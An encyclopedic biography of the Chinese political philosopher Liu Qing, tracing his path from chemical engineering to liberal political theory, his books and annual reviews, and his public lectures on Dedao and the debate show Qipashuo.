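# Liu Qing (刘擎): career, books and public lectures of a Chinese political philosopher

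## From chemical engineering to a Minnesota doctorate, 1978–2003

Liu Qing (刘擎, born 1963) is a Chinese political philosopher and historian of ideas at East China Normal University (ECNU) in Shanghai. Academic readers know him for his writing on liberalism and for a yearly critical survey of Western intellectual life he began in 2003. He reached a much larger audience after 2020 through a paid audio course on the app Dedao (得到) and as a mentor on the online debate show Qipashuo (奇葩说).

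### Qinghai and Shanghai

Most of the detail about Liu's early life comes from an April 2020 magazine profile by the journalist Li Zongtao, available in English in David Ownby's *Liu Qing Interview with Southern People Weekly*. Ownby, a historian who knows Liu well, fairly calls it "a bit of a puff piece", but its account of his childhood is specific enough to be useful. Liu's father was a technician at Shanghai People's Radio and his mother sang in the station's choir. In the 1950s they answered a government call to build a radio station in Qinghai, on the Tibetan plateau. They planned to stay four years but stayed twenty. The family lived on the campus of the Qinghai Teacher's Institute, where a neighbour who was a "rightist" (the Party's label for people it had purged as critics in the late 1950s) taught the boy to recite Mayakovsky and Esenin.

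Galway and Hua (2019) write instead, in *Introduction to Liberalism in the Chinese Context*, that Liu was born in Shanghai and spent much of his youth in Xinjiang, the region north-west of Qinghai. Xinjiang appears to be a mistake, because Li names the campus, the neighbours and the Qinghai prefectures of Yushu and Guoluo, where Liu's father took him along to run wires and set up loudspeakers. Ownby, who co-edited the book containing the Xinjiang version, also keeps Qinghai in his own translation. Liu may well have been born in Shanghai, but if so it was on a trip home, since his parents had moved west before 1963.

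In 1978 Liu entered the East China Textile Institute of Technology, now Donghua University, to study polymer chemistry. East China Normal University lists a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering in 1982, a master's in 1985, and then six years as a lecturer in the textile institute's social sciences department.

An episode during his master's course helps explain why Liu changed fields. He had twice won prizes in Shanghai's student speech contests, and in October 1983 the Communist Youth League put him in a delegation that toured Beijing giving patriotic speeches. Liu recalls in *The Emergence of Independent Minds in the 1980s* (2017) that his speech emphasized the humanist side of Marxism and drew on a famous article by the Party theorist Zhou Yang. Critics at *Red Flag*, the Central Committee's official journal, told him that he had misunderstood Marxism and warned him that the Party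 was about to launch a campaign against "spiritual pollution". He rewrote the speech overnight, with less about the individual and more about young people's duty to the motherland, and the *People's Daily* printed the new version. Two days after his return, the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui bao* put him on its front page as a model student, both "red and expert".

Almost every promising career in China then depended on the state, and Liu admits that the offer tempted him, but he turned it down. He writes that the person in the newspaper was a fabrication and that living as that person would have meant "self-alienation". Years later he found a better word, "authenticity", in the work of the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, meaning the ideal of being true to oneself. Liu was describing in middle age what he felt at twenty, using terms from his later reading, but the same ideal reappears in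 his teaching.

Liu also became friends with the playwright Tao Jun through the trip. In 1985 they and two other students founded White Bat, by Liu's account the first independent theatre group in Shanghai. Its first production, *To Be or Not To Be*, mixed lines from Shakespeare's four great tragedies with the group's own imitations, so that Hamlet, Lear, Macbeth and Othello seemed to be talking to a modern Chinese youth. Liu, whose business card at the time read "poet and playwright", played the youth. The cast wore burlap sacks on a stage of ten square metres, and in 1986 they took the play to China's first Shakespeare festival. In a 1987 article the members compared experimental theatre with the scientific laboratory, a natural comparison for Liu, who had two engineering degrees.

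### Two patrons and Max Weber

Chinese intellectual life in the late 1980s depended largely on translation. Gan Yang and Jin Guantao each oversaw a book series that reintroduced Western thought after the isolation of the Mao years, and Ownby ranks them as probably the most important Chinese intellectuals of the decade. Liu came to know both within a few months.

In the summer of 1988 Liu went to Beijing for Gan's first workshop for young university teachers. Over about twenty days he heard lectures on Nietzsche, Marcuse, Heidegger, Sartre, Weber and Camus, and at the end Gan recommended him as an outstanding scholar. In October Liu travelled to Chengdu, officially as a journalist, for a conference Jin had organised on China and the twenty-first century. Jin presented a theory of modernisation built on Max Weber's ideas of rationality and depersonalisation. The audience seemed lost, so Liu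 stood up and, by his own account, explained in five minutes what Jin had failed to get across in more than half an hour. Jin joined him at his table during the meal, where they argued about Karl Popper, and that night asked Liu to consider doing a doctorate under him.

Liu never took up the offer, but Jin brought him to conferences and lectures so often that people took Liu for his disciple. Jin also urged him to read Weber and the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Liu had already heard Weber's name from the philosopher Li Zehou and attended the workshop lecture on him, but Jin led him to study Weber's work.

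Much of what Liu later taught started from Weber's idea of disenchantment, the modern loss of shared belief in sacred or transcendent standards. People may still believe in God or in a natural moral order, but they can no longer assume that such a standard is obvious to everyone. Liu told Li Zongtao in 2020 that individuals therefore have to find something else to guide their lives, and societies have to find basic norms that their members will accept as legitimate without a common faith. He thinks disenchantment cannot be undone, because nobody can reverse the mobility that industry, commerce and cities have created.

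### "Where did things go wrong?"

Liu left for the United States in the summer of 1991, two years after the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. At a farewell dinner, a reformist senior Party theorist asked him where the reformers had gone wrong with young people. The theorist wished the students had been more patient. Liu in effect answers him at length in an essay that began as a talk in 2013.

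He argues that the reformers had undermined themselves. Under Mao, the Party based its authority on a claim to scientific truth and on the sacredness of the revolution and its leader. To discredit Maoist dogma, Deng Xiaoping's allies adopted the slogan that practice is the sole criterion of truth. The slogan removed the sacredness, but it also opened the Party's claim to truth to counter-examples, while the Party still allowed nobody to dispute that claim. Students who took the slogan seriously were bound to run into that limit, and they did in 1987, when the Party launched a campaign against "bourgeois liberalisation". On this account, more patience would have changed little, because the young no longer wanted a kinder paternal government and had begun to object to paternalism itself.

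The other half of the essay is about university campuses, where students ran hundreds of reading groups, salons, magazines and drama clubs. Liu considers the objections that these groups depended on state institutions for their rooms and legal standing, had no common leadership or programme, and would have seemed unremarkable on a Western campus. He concedes that they weren't institutionally independent, but finds their independence in a shared language of values and attitudes that official doctrine no longer controlled. In his best example, a student reading Milan Kundera renames the compulsory political study session "the unbearable boringness of Wednesday afternoons", and his roommates smile.

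Liu's account is convincing as a description of his own circle, but it rests on one participant's memory and may overstate how far his whole generation was heading in the same direction. The historian Xu Jilin, later his colleague, was more cautious in *啟蒙的命運* ("The Fate of Enlightenment", 1998). In Xu's view, the intellectuals of the 1980s shared an attitude but held widely different ideas, and the quarrels of the 1990s grew out of those differences.

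### Marquette and Minnesota

Liu's first American university was Marquette, a small Catholic institution in Milwaukee, where he received a master's degree in political science in 1994. His teacher there was James Rhodes, the head of the department, who knew the classics deeply. Rhodes had studied with Eric Voegelin, an Austrian-American philosopher of politics and religion, and had sat in on classes taught by Leo Strauss, who believed that the great philosophers hid their real teaching between the lines. Liu continued to value the distinction Rhodes taught him between arguing to win and arguing to find the truth. In 2006, as Strauss was becoming fashionable in China, Liu brought Rhodes to Shanghai to teach a short course on Voegelin and introduce Chinese scholars to a different kind of conservative.

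He moved from Marquette to the University of Minnesota, where he worked as a teaching assistant from 1994 to 1998. Li Zongtao reports that Liu spoke for more than two hours at his doctoral defence and stunned the examiners. Liu remembers that when he teased his adviser about books the man had not read, the adviser cheerfully admitted it. He contrasts this with China, where in his view parents, teachers and scholars never admit a mistake. Neither Li's profile nor the university's includes the adviser's name or the title of the dissertation.

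Liu received his doctorate in 2003, five years after his teaching in the United States ended. He had taken a job in Hong Kong, which partly explains the gap. In the introduction to his translation of Liu's *Liberalism in Contemporary China*, Matthew Galway writes that Liu held posts in Hong Kong during the doctorate, and East China Normal University dates the first of them to 2000. Counting from 1991, the nine years Liu says he spent in the United States also end in 2000. He therefore probably stayed there for two years after his last teaching post and finished the degree from Hong Kong. It is unclear why his American teaching ended in 1998.

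In his first year at Minnesota, Liu held what East China Normal University lists as a MacArthur fellowship of the Interdisciplinary Program on Peace and International Cooperation. *Liu Qing*, a short profile from the Harvard-Yenching Institute, describes it only as a fellowship from the MacArthur Foundation in 1994–95, which many readers could mistake for the foundation's "genius" grant.

Liu later told Li that the 1980s had been exciting but a little grandiose, that America had calmed him down, and that he now liked himself better.

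### Hong Kong, the liberals and the New Left

In 2000 Liu joined the Institute of Chinese Studies at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where some of his colleagues were people he had met in Chengdu. Liu Qingfeng, the editor of the institute's bimonthly *Twenty-First Century*, looks back over ten years of the journal in *十年回眸* (2000). She recalls that she and Jin Guantao came to the institute in April 1989 for a five-month visit, at the invitation of its director, Chen Fangzheng, who had also been at the Chengdu conference. The killings of 4 June then cut the couple off from their former life. They and their friends in Hong Kong resolved that the mainland's decade of open thinking should not end there, and the journal grew out of that resolve.

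Liu was a research associate at the institute until 2003 and the journal's associate editor in 2002–03. He also edited Century China, a website for Chinese intellectuals, from 2000, and in 2002 he and Kwan Siu-chun published a volume of essays on liberalism and Chinese modernity. These jobs put him close to the main dispute in Chinese thought at the time, which had peaked in 1998 and 1999, partly in *Twenty-First Century*.

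The two camps were the Chinese liberals, who stressed individual rights and limits on power, and the New Left, who criticised markets and Western models. Market reform had brought growth, but also corruption and a widening gap between rich and poor, and the camps disagreed about the cause of these problems. Lu Mingjun (2008), in *古今之辯*, a survey of these debates, explains that liberals drew on Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman and blamed political power that had not withdrawn from the market. Their remedies were freedom from interference, representative government and fair procedures. Xu Youyu (1999), in *自由主义与当代中国*, made a similar liberal case for the rule of law, checks on power and civil rights. New Left writers drew on Western Marxism and theories of radical democracy. They pointed to the plunder of state property during the reforms and wanted the state to intervene and citizens to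 take part in government directly.

The name "New Left" was a handicap. Gan Yang, who had been Liu's patron in 1988, was by now one of the camp's leading figures. In *Liberalism* (1999), he asked whether the liberals' doctrine was meant for aristocrats or for the people. In *中国自由左派的由来* (2000), he complained that "left" was purely a term of abuse in mainland China, because reform had begun as a revolt against the far left. He proposed "liberal left" instead, arguing that both camps had come out of a split among the liberals of the 1990s. The label is self-serving, but it fits the biographies of people like Gan fairly well.

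Liu took part in an attempt to get past the division. A bibliography at the University of British Columbia (UBC) lists "In Search of a 'Third Way'", a conversation between Liu, Luo Gang and Xue Yi, moderated by Xu Jilin and translated by the Australian sinologist Geremie Barmé for a 2001 volume. As Lu describes it, the "third way" in this Chinese debate meant accepting constitutional democracy, as the liberals did, but also wanting more than elections. Its supporters used the American theorist of justice John Rawls and the German theorist of public debate Jürgen Habermas to argue for active citizenship and open discussion of public affairs.

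European social democrats were also using the phrase "third way" for their own retreat from the old left. The liberal historian Qin Hui was wary of importing it. The title of his essay *「第三條道路」，還是共同的底線？* translates as "A 'Third Way', or a Common Baseline?"

Liu read thinkers from different camps in these years. In August 1999 he published an essay in *Twenty-First Century* on Chantal Mouffe, a political theorist of the European left. According to *編後語*, the editors' afterword to that issue, he held that all the left's major institutional programmes had failed and that its thinkers urgently needed a new strategy. He then set out Mouffe's strategy, which was to give up revolution but stay radical, and to rebuild the idea of citizenship around freedom and equality for all. Liu later became known for a liberal position, and explaining Mouffe's ideas did not make him her follower.

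In *「學術」與「思想」的分裂*, a 2005 essay on the split between scholarship and public thought, Liu credited the debates since 1992 with opening new room for discussion, but wrote that personal attacks and hostility had divided the intellectual world and prevented progress on important questions. Xu Jilin was harsher the same year in *啟蒙的自我瓦解*, writing that a single public world of thought had ceased to exist by the end of the 1990s. Liu had by then returned to Shanghai, where he became an associate professor of history at ECNU in July 2003.

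## Scholarship at East China Normal University, 2003–2019

Liu spent his first eight years at East China Normal University as a historian. He became a full professor of history in November 2007, during a Fulbright year, and vice-dean of the School of Advanced International and Area Studies in 2012. The university moved him to political science in July 2013. He chaired that department from December 2013 to June 2020 and was named Zijiang Distinguished Professor in October 2019.

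In early 2016 Jiang Xulin, a colleague in the department, took his own life, and Liu gave the eulogy. About a week later, according to the profile Ownby translated, Liu opened his graduate seminar on modern Western thought by telling students that he wanted to continue Jiang's unfinished reflection on how a person can live with uncertainty. Jiang had sat in on Liu's class in 2010.

Liu could be severe with students' prose. In 2007 Ma Hualing handed in a first paper on the quarrel between Leo Strauss and Isaiah Berlin, the British historian of ideas. Liu covered it in red ink, called it empty and compared its style to that of "a very bad poet". He told Ma to write something plain about Berlin and relativism instead, first explaining where the question came from and what others had written about it, then giving his own arguments.

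### Translations and books

Much of Liu's early work at the university was translation. In 2005 he published a Chinese version of *The Irony of Free Speech* by Owen Fiss, an American legal scholar who argues that the state can enlarge free speech as well as threaten it. His translations of *The Legacy of Isaiah Berlin*, edited by Mark Lilla and others, and Charles Larmore's *The Morals of Modernity* followed in 2006 and 2010. He later translated Paul Franco's introduction to the conservative philosopher Michael Oakeshott (2014) and, with others, Charles Taylor's *A Secular Age* (2016). Liu draws on Larmore, Lilla and Taylor in his own argument about liberalism in China.

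In *Facing the Predicament of Plural Value Conflicts*, Liu addresses a problem in Berlin's thought. Berlin was a liberal, but he also held that genuine values can conflict and that no common scale ranks them. If no value outranks all the others, it is unclear why a society should give priority to individual liberty. Liu works through the replies of contemporary liberals and concludes that the solution is anti-foundationalist, defending liberal principles without first deriving them from some ultimate truth.

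His own books of these years began with the essay collection *Look One Way and Row Another* (2005). The title of *The Undetermined Moment: Modernity and Western Thought* (2006) suits a view he explained to Li Zongtao in the 2020 interview Ownby translated. Older scholars he admired, such as Lin Yusheng and Wang Yuanhua, had seen the contradictions of modern life as the darkness before dawn. Liu is much less certain, and expects supporters of rival solutions to compete and learn from one another, with some progress but no final answer.

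*The Age of Quarrel* (2013) covers contemporary intellectual debates in the West. Liu had by then been reviewing these debates annually for ten years, and the book probably draws on those reviews. (The English version of Li's interview calls it *The Age of Strife* and dates it to 2003, apparently by mistake.) When Li mentioned the book and asked where the world was heading, Liu answered that modernity's achievements may have lasted only because tradition still held modernity in check.

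*The Myth of Chineseness* came out in the same year. In his 2013 essay on liberalism, Liu uses the phrase for the belief that Chinese culture has a fixed essence. He writes that people arrive at this belief by reducing Chinese culture to traditional culture, traditional culture to Confucianism, and Confucianism to its classics. Liu counts at least four traditions in China today: the ancient one, the New Culture of the May Fourth period (the iconoclastic movement of the 1910s and 1920s), the socialism of the People's Republic, and the culture of the reform era. He points out that Chinese people now spend far more time learning foreign languages than classical Chinese.

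### The annual review

By April 2020 Liu had written his annual review of Western thought for seventeen years, so the series was still running when he began to teach a mass audience. The 2019 review had three parts. In 2021 he published a book on the same subject, which the Harvard-Yenching Institute lists as *Great Reversal: Intellectual Trends in the West since 2000*.

Choosing what to include is the hard part of such a survey. The philosopher Zhou Lian told Li that Liu reads very widely, then picks the topics that best represent the year or point to what may come next. Liu's remarks on intellectual history, in Ownby's translation, suggest how he chooses. He thinks the most profound or refined theory is not always the most worth studying, and he cares more about ideas that enter public culture and shape how people behave, even people who have never heard of the thinkers concerned. He adds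 that such ideas may well be flawed. His interest in them would explain why the reviews cover social and political currents as well as academic ones.

Another philosopher, Chen Jiaying, said that nobody else in China could do it. Both men were speaking for an admiring profile, and Zhou had contributed to a symposium on secularisation and transcendence that Liu hosted in an East China Normal University volume. Their praise is good evidence that Chinese philosophers read and valued the reviews, but weaker evidence that the reviews are accurate. Xu Jilin, who wrote for the same symposium, told Li that Liu was at his best as a performer, rather than as a professor or scholar, because his presence livened up any academic gathering.

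### Commercial media and the public sphere

Liu wrote about the media and social change in China with Barrett McCormick, a political scientist at Marquette, where Liu had been a research assistant in the early 1990s. East China Normal University lists a 2003 chapter on globalisation and the Chinese media and a 2011 article in the journal *boundary 2*. Both are about the prospects for a public sphere, Jürgen Habermas's term for the space in which private citizens debate public affairs. Liu also lectured on the subject in Tokyo in 2006 and San Diego in 2008.

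By 2013 Liu had argued in an essay that the commercialisation of the mass media since China's reforms had led a public sphere to emerge and let people express increasingly diverse views and tastes. He added that the internet had then given anyone with a basic education access to information from all over the world. But he also named freedom of speech among the liberal principles that the reforms had run counter to.

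### A case for liberalism from Chinese conditions

Liu made the media research part of a larger argument in "Liberalism in the Chinese Context: Potential and Predicaments", published in the journal *Open Era* in 2013. He had presented earlier versions at conferences in Vancouver, Hong Kong and Bergen. China's National Social Sciences Foundation funded the work as part of a project on the country's "social, spiritual, and cultural life".

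Liu wants to show that liberalism suits China because of what Chinese society has become. He begins by giving up two common defences of liberalism, that it fits a universal human nature and that history is heading towards it. Many Chinese readers regard liberalism as an instrument of Western dominance, and neither argument would persuade them.

Liu responds to the charge that liberalism is foreign to China. Scholars often compare a foreign idea to a transplanted plant, whose survival depends on the local soil. Liu accepts the comparison but adds that plants also change the soil, whether they flourish or struggle, so one failed transplant doesn't mean the next will fail. Marxism was foreign too, but after decades of planned economy, work units and the Cultural Revolution, it would be strange to call it external to China.

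He then borrows Taylor's idea of the social imaginary, ordinary people's largely untheoretical understanding of how their society works and ought to work. A theory enters it only if people can use it to make sense of their daily lives, whatever its philosophical merit. For example, Liu sees no philosophical reason to prefer linear time to cyclical time, but the linear idea became dominant because it helped people cope with modern society.

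Liu argues that three changes have remade the Chinese social imaginary and are almost irreversible. The oldest is equality, which every major movement since the 1911 revolution has professed, including the Communist one. Individualism came later and indirectly. Under Mao, the state broke the hold of clan and local community but put people into work units and communes, so one collective identity replaced another. Millions of people began to move, sign contracts and acquire property in their own names only with the market reforms. Liu sees signs of this change in words that have entered common use, such as "taxpayer", "shareholder", "vehicle owner" and "privacy".

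The third change is pluralism. Following Larmore, Liu distinguishes the *fact* of pluralism from *value* pluralism, the philosophical doctrine Berlin defended. People who recognise that their neighbours include Buddhists, Maoists, Christians and vegetarians accept the fact without necessarily accepting the doctrine. Liu claims only that the fact has become common knowledge in China, where people no longer call one another "comrade" in the old sense.

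Liu tests the rival programmes against these changes. Traditional socialism can satisfy the demand for equality but has trouble with individuals and their differences. Confucianism has developed its teaching on inner cultivation, but this does not provide principles for modern politics, and Confucians who offer a political programme tend to treat modernity as a foreign influence that China can still reverse. He thinks a Confucian liberalism might be promising if it can adapt without losing its ethical core.

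Liberalism does better because it starts from disagreement. Liu bases it on the principle of equal respect, which he takes from Larmore, Rawls and the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Critics complain that liberals preach neutrality between ways of life while promoting a value of their own. Liu replies that neutrality was never meant to be value-free. A state that follows this principle doesn't favor a monk's way of life over a stockbroker's, but it requires them to respect each other as equals, and in politics that requirement overrides any creed that conflicts with it.

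Liu is an egalitarian liberal, and he answers the New Left's complaint about the market from that position. Following Dworkin, he treats the market as a means to equality, which the state may restrict when it starts to produce inequality. He blames corruption and inequality in China on market reform without the rule of law or democratic supervision, and accuses crony capitalists of quoting liberal theory selectively.

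### What liberalism leaves out

Liu thinks the market problem is hard in practice but not in theory. He worries more about a flaw in liberalism itself. After the wars of religion, European liberals kept peace by moving questions of ultimate meaning out of politics. Liu argues that liberals therefore have little to offer people who still want such meaning from their families or their country.

His best evidence is the Spring Festival. Over about forty days, more than two hundred million people travel, most of them migrant workers, and many queue overnight for tickets. If they only wanted food, entertainment and a family visit, they could have these more cheaply at another time of year. They go because being home for the New Year expresses gratitude and filial duty. Yet the rush exists only because these same people left home to earn money. Liu thinks the two motives conflict within the same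 person, and that many Chinese who accept liberal justice intellectually feel that it fails to protect something they value.

The same is true of the state, where the danger is greater. Liberals usually regard the state as a tool that employs officials, provides services and redistributes money. Liu thinks many people also want something sacred from it, a cause larger than themselves. He traces this wish from the old idea of *tianxia* ("all under heaven") through Kang Youwei's vision of a world of great harmony and Mao's world revolution to present-day talk of national rejuvenation. Liberals who attribute this wish entirely to propaganda will fail to contain it, he warns, and it may return like a ghost looking for a new body, as extreme nationalism or even fascism.

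Liu's remedy is much less developed than his diagnosis. He looks for support for equal respect in Confucian benevolence and forbearance and in the socialist attack on hierarchy. He also asks liberals to open themselves to emotional and spiritual life. He suggests as models a less purely rational form of Habermas's constitutional patriotism (loyalty to a constitution's principles) and "perfectionist" liberalism, which allows the state to promote good ways of living. Perfectionism is hard to reconcile with his defence of neutrality. A state that encourages filial piety, for example, favours a particular way of living, and Liu does not explain how far it may go before it stops treating dissenters with equal respect.

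### Objections and replies

Liu himself raises the most serious objection, on behalf of socialists and Confucians who want the state to restore moral unity. Liberals who recommend peaceful coexistence are already ranking peace above truth or virtue, and nobody has to accept that ranking. These opponents may agree that China is full of conflicting beliefs and still see this as a disorder that the state should cure.

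Liu answers by asking how the cure would work. If persuasion and education fail, he argues, the state must turn to suppression, and he asks what would justify the violence and where it would stop. People who set out to purge heterodoxy have often been purged next, and he adds that Chinese liberalism revived after the 1980s partly in reaction to the Cultural Revolution. This is a strong argument against a violent programme, but a weaker one against a state that works patiently through schools and media. Liu admits that his opponents may remain unconvinced. He also concedes in a note that it is controversial to judge an idea desirable because it fits the social imaginary. This is the weakest point in his argument, because a society can become individualistic without individualism being good for it.

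A liberal might also doubt Liu's optimism because China has no real liberal tradition, as Gao Quanxi argues in *Political Maturity*. Gao agrees that economic individualism and demands for rights have taken deep root since the reforms. But in his view even Hu Shi, the country's pioneering liberal, fought no intellectual battles comparable to those of Locke, Rousseau or Adam Smith, who dealt with the individual, the community and the state together. Gao was writing about Chinese liberalism in general, not replying to Liu. Liu could use his comparison with transplanted plants to answer that a weak past does not determine the future. However, he largely shares Gao's complaint about the state, since he too says that liberals lack a full and positive theory of it.

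### New internationalism and the other caves

When Li asked in 2020 about his more original theoretical work, Liu named a project on the move from the ideal of *tianxia* to a "new internationalism" (also translatable as "new cosmopolitanism"). He had been writing on it since at least 2015. It addresses the worry about nationalism in the liberalism essay by offering people a larger community than the nation to belong to.

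Liu accepts that attachment to one's own place is strong. But if it could not change, he says in Ownby's translation, nation-states would never have formed and people would still live in tribes or small feudal domains. He therefore asks why the community people imagine themselves part of should stop at the nation. This history shows that loyalties can widen, but it is weaker evidence that they will, since nation-states had armies, schools and tax offices to help build wider loyalties, and a world community has little of the kind.

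Liu reinterprets Plato's allegory of the cave to explain how people come to question their loyalties. Plato's prisoners take shadows on a wall for reality until one of them climbs out and sees the sun. Many people now suspect that anyone who leaves a cave only walks into another one. Liu thinks that even this would be enough to start the questioning. Someone who sees other caves realises for the first time that home is a cave too, just as people notice that they speak a dialect only when they hear a different one. It follows that a completely closed society could not examine itself.

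Liu gives the everyday example of beating children. When he was young, Chinese parents took it for granted, and a proverb held that the rod made dutiful sons. People could reconsider their own culture after they encountered one in which parents did not beat their children and order did not collapse. The comparison shows that the custom was unnecessary. Judging it wrong also requires a standard for comparing caves, which Liu's version of the cave story lacks because it has no sun.

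He applies the same idea in both directions between China and the West. *China's Intellectual Reform from the Perspective of the Spread of Chinese Learning* (Liu, 2015) reviews a book by the American political theorist Leigh Jenco, who treats modern Chinese debates as a model of "learning from the other". Liu welcomed the book as a way for Western theory to overcome its self-centredness, and as part of a trend of Western scholars looking for universal theories in Chinese thought. He continued the project during his 2023–24 visit to the Harvard-Yenching Institute, where he gave a talk on whether *tianxia* could help restrain ultranationalism.

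## A paid course and a debate show, 2020–2022

Liu's paid course on modern Western thought opened on the app Dedao on 23 February 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic. He called his opening lecture "being an awakened 'modern person'", and a later book of his, 《做一个清醒的现代人》, has nearly the same title. The Chinese word 清醒 can also mean sober or clear-headed, which fits the course better than "awakened", since Liu describes modern people's situation and mostly leaves them to decide what to do about it.

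In the April 2020 interview that Ownby translated, Liu said he had left out the classics because the course was about the twentieth century and its crises. He chose thinkers who had directly and obviously influenced public culture, the same test he applies to intellectual history in general.

### Nineteen thinkers

The lectures became *Lectures on Modern Western Thought*, a 384-page book published in January 2021. Liu organised it for listeners with no training in philosophy. According to the contents list on Goodreads, each part begins with a lecture he calls a "signpost", and many of the other lectures have questions as titles, such as "Was the Holocaust caused by madness?"

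The first part of the book covers only Max Weber, whom Liu treats as the thinker with whom modern thought matured. The next part covers Nietzsche, Freud and Sartre under the heading of modern people's spiritual crisis. Liu then discusses the disasters of the twentieth century through Zygmunt Bauman, Hannah Arendt, Karl Popper, Friedrich Hayek, Isaiah Berlin and Herbert Marcuse. The part on liberalism and its critics covers John Rawls, Robert Nozick, Ronald Dworkin, Michael Sandel, Michael Walzer, Charles Taylor and Jürgen Habermas. The book ends with Francis Fukuyama's and Samuel Huntington's rival forecasts of the world after the Cold War.

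Freud and Sartre easily meet Liu's standard of influence on public culture. Dworkin and Walzer are less obvious choices, since few people outside universities have heard of them. Their ideas may have reached people who don't know their names, but Liu probably devoted seven lectures to liberal theory and its critics partly because that is what he knows best.

His treatment of Nietzsche, as one reader summarises it, is typical of how he teaches. Liu argues that things can be worth doing even if life has no built-in meaning. Many people think otherwise, but their conclusion depends on the belief that only some absolute essence behind the world can give life value. People who give up that belief can accept Nietzsche's diagnosis and still create values by the way they live. Liu then uses Sartre to explain why they may prefer not to create their own values. People try to give themselves a fixed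 identity through possessions, saying "I am a collector" or "I am an expert gamer", but a finite possession cannot settle what someone will become.

### Three marks of modernity

Liu told Li Zongtao that modern people share three ideas the ancients would not have understood: equality, individualism and pluralism. In 2013 he had found the same ideas in the Chinese social imaginary and used them to argue for liberalism. With Li he was more interested in the questions they leave unsettled.

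Liu uses equality to mean that people no longer accept a legal or moral division into high and low, although differences of status persist everywhere. Individualism means that each person has some part of life in which others may advise or criticise, but only that person decides and bears the responsibility. Modern people therefore reject arranged marriages, even though Liu says such marriages are not necessarily worse than freely chosen ones. Pluralism means accepting other people's beliefs and ways of life as legitimate, as well as knowing that they differ from one's own.

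These ideas leave open the question of how to live. Liu says the difficulty is that there are too many answers and no obvious way to choose among them. Autonomy means governing one's own life, but most people understand it as getting what they want, so it gives them little help in choosing. Kant demanded that people use reason to examine their will. Liu thinks this is too much to expect in practice, and that modern societies have no clear standard for doing it. Equality makes the problem worse, because anyone who urges other people to think harder about their wishes seems to be claiming to know better.

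Liu suspects that tradition has so far restrained modernity. If he is right, then once the old customs disappear, modern values may start to undermine the institutions that people built on those values.

### Marriage for love, and voting

Liu's main example is marriage. People in the past sometimes fell in love and then married, but they did not think marriage required love. Their great love stories, like *Romeo and Juliet*, mostly end badly. The idea that love should be the foundation of marriage took hold in Europe and North America only about two hundred years ago. Some people warned at the time that it would make marriage unstable, because love comes without reflection and often makes little sense even to the person who feels it.

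Marriage survived nonetheless, which Liu calls "nothing short of a miracle". He attributes this to couples having other reasons to stay together. He cites the American historian Stephanie Coontz, who describes four social changes that have weakened those reasons, evidently the same four listed in a reader's notes on the *Lectures*. Psychology and ideas of equality led people to accept that women have sexual desires. Industry and cities made people's standing less dependent on being married, and relatives and neighbours lost much of their power to interfere. Contraception and fairer laws for children born outside marriage made sexual freedom less risky. Wives came to depend less on their husbands' income, and husbands less on their wives' housework. Liu concludes that marriage for love is likely to fall apart once it has fully developed, and he sees a sign of this in the many young people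 who fall in love but do not want to marry.

The history is plausible, but it does not quite show that love marriage undermines itself. Contraception and domestic appliances did not come from the ideal of marrying for love. Couples who separate when they stop loving each other are also acting on that ideal, so a rising divorce rate may show that people now take it more seriously. Liu's claim is easier to defend if he means only that love alone cannot give marriage the stability people used to expect.

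He then asks whether democracy has the same weakness. Modern politics treats the will of the people as the highest source of legitimacy. Liu asks who the people are, how millions of citizens come to have a common will, and why that will should be right when individual voters change their minds and outsiders manipulate them. In practice, citizens of Western democracies vote for what they prefer. Apart from age limits, he says, nothing keeps "unqualified citizens" from voting, so the only restraint is the voters' own will. He connects this with the rise of populism in Europe and the United States.

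The comparison is useful up to a point, since a ballot, like "I do", can express an unexamined wish. But either partner can end a marriage, whereas a voter who loses an election still has to obey the winner. The people who designed modern democracies knew that majorities could be rash, so they added constitutions, courts and second chambers to restrain them. These are modern inventions, so they need not disappear along with tradition. Liu mentions constitutional theory as one place to look for answers but does not pursue it. He could reply that such institutions work only while politicians and voters respect certain unwritten rules, such as that losers concede, and that these rules may be fading as neighbours' influence on marriages did. That would be a better argument than his remark about unqualified citizens, which is hard to reconcile with equality unless he can say who would decide who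 qualifies.

Liu also applies his questions only to Western democracies. A government that claims to embody the people's will but holds no competitive elections has at least as much trouble showing what that will is.

### A mentor on Qipashuo

Qipashuo, known in English as I Can I BB, ran for seven seasons on the video platform iQiyi from 2014 to 2021, with Ma Dong as host. He Chenjie (2020), in *I Can I BB*, describes its aim as finding the best talker among all the world's Chinese speakers. The producers collected suggestions for motions on social media and put them to a public poll. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *I Can I BB*, lists the resulting motions, such as "Should we check our partner's phone?" Early contestants were often trained university debaters, but the show also recruited actors, students and professors.

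The mentors were established public figures who commented on the contestants' arguments and, in the first season, decided at the end of each episode who stayed. RADII's *China’s Hottest TV Show Right Now is Striving to Provide Space for Mainstream Debate* credits them with bringing different perspectives to the motions. Luo Zhenyu, the founder of Dedao, was an earlier mentor. Another, the Taiwanese writer and presenter Kevin Tsai, moved many viewers to tears in a 2015 debate on whether gay people should come out to their parents, according to What's on Weibo, a site that follows Chinese social media.

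Liu joined Tsai, the comedian Li Dan and the economist Xue Zhaofeng as a mentor for the seventh season, which began in December 2020. The main debates started on 7 January 2021, within days of the publication of the *Lectures*.

The entry says that the fourth season reached 780 million viewers. That season appeared in 2017, before Liu joined the show. China had slightly fewer than 780 million internet users then, so the number must count views, many of them by the same people. It still gives a rough idea of the show's audience, which was far larger than any academic journal's.

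Liu's best-known contribution was a short phrase from Kant, "people are the purpose". His colleague Xu Jilin writes in *Redimensioning the Enlightenment* (2021) that it became one of the most searched items online the same day, and that young viewers found in it a reason to refuse a boss who wanted them to work overtime. Xu's mention of overtime suggests that Liu was speaking on the motion of 16 January 2021, "Should I return a work message after work?"

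Kant's principle is that people have their own worth, so nobody may treat them merely as tools for someone else's goals. If an employer expects answers at any hour, the employee's evening becomes one more resource for the company. Xu presents Liu as the opponent of Xue, who stood for "economic man", the person who weighs every choice by its costs and returns. An economist who reasons this way could accept midnight messages if the pay made up for them. Liu's Kantian principle explains why pay may not be enough, but it does not settle the motion. Kant objected to treating people *merely* as means, and an employee who agreed to be on call is not obviously being treated that way, though much depends on how free the agreement was.

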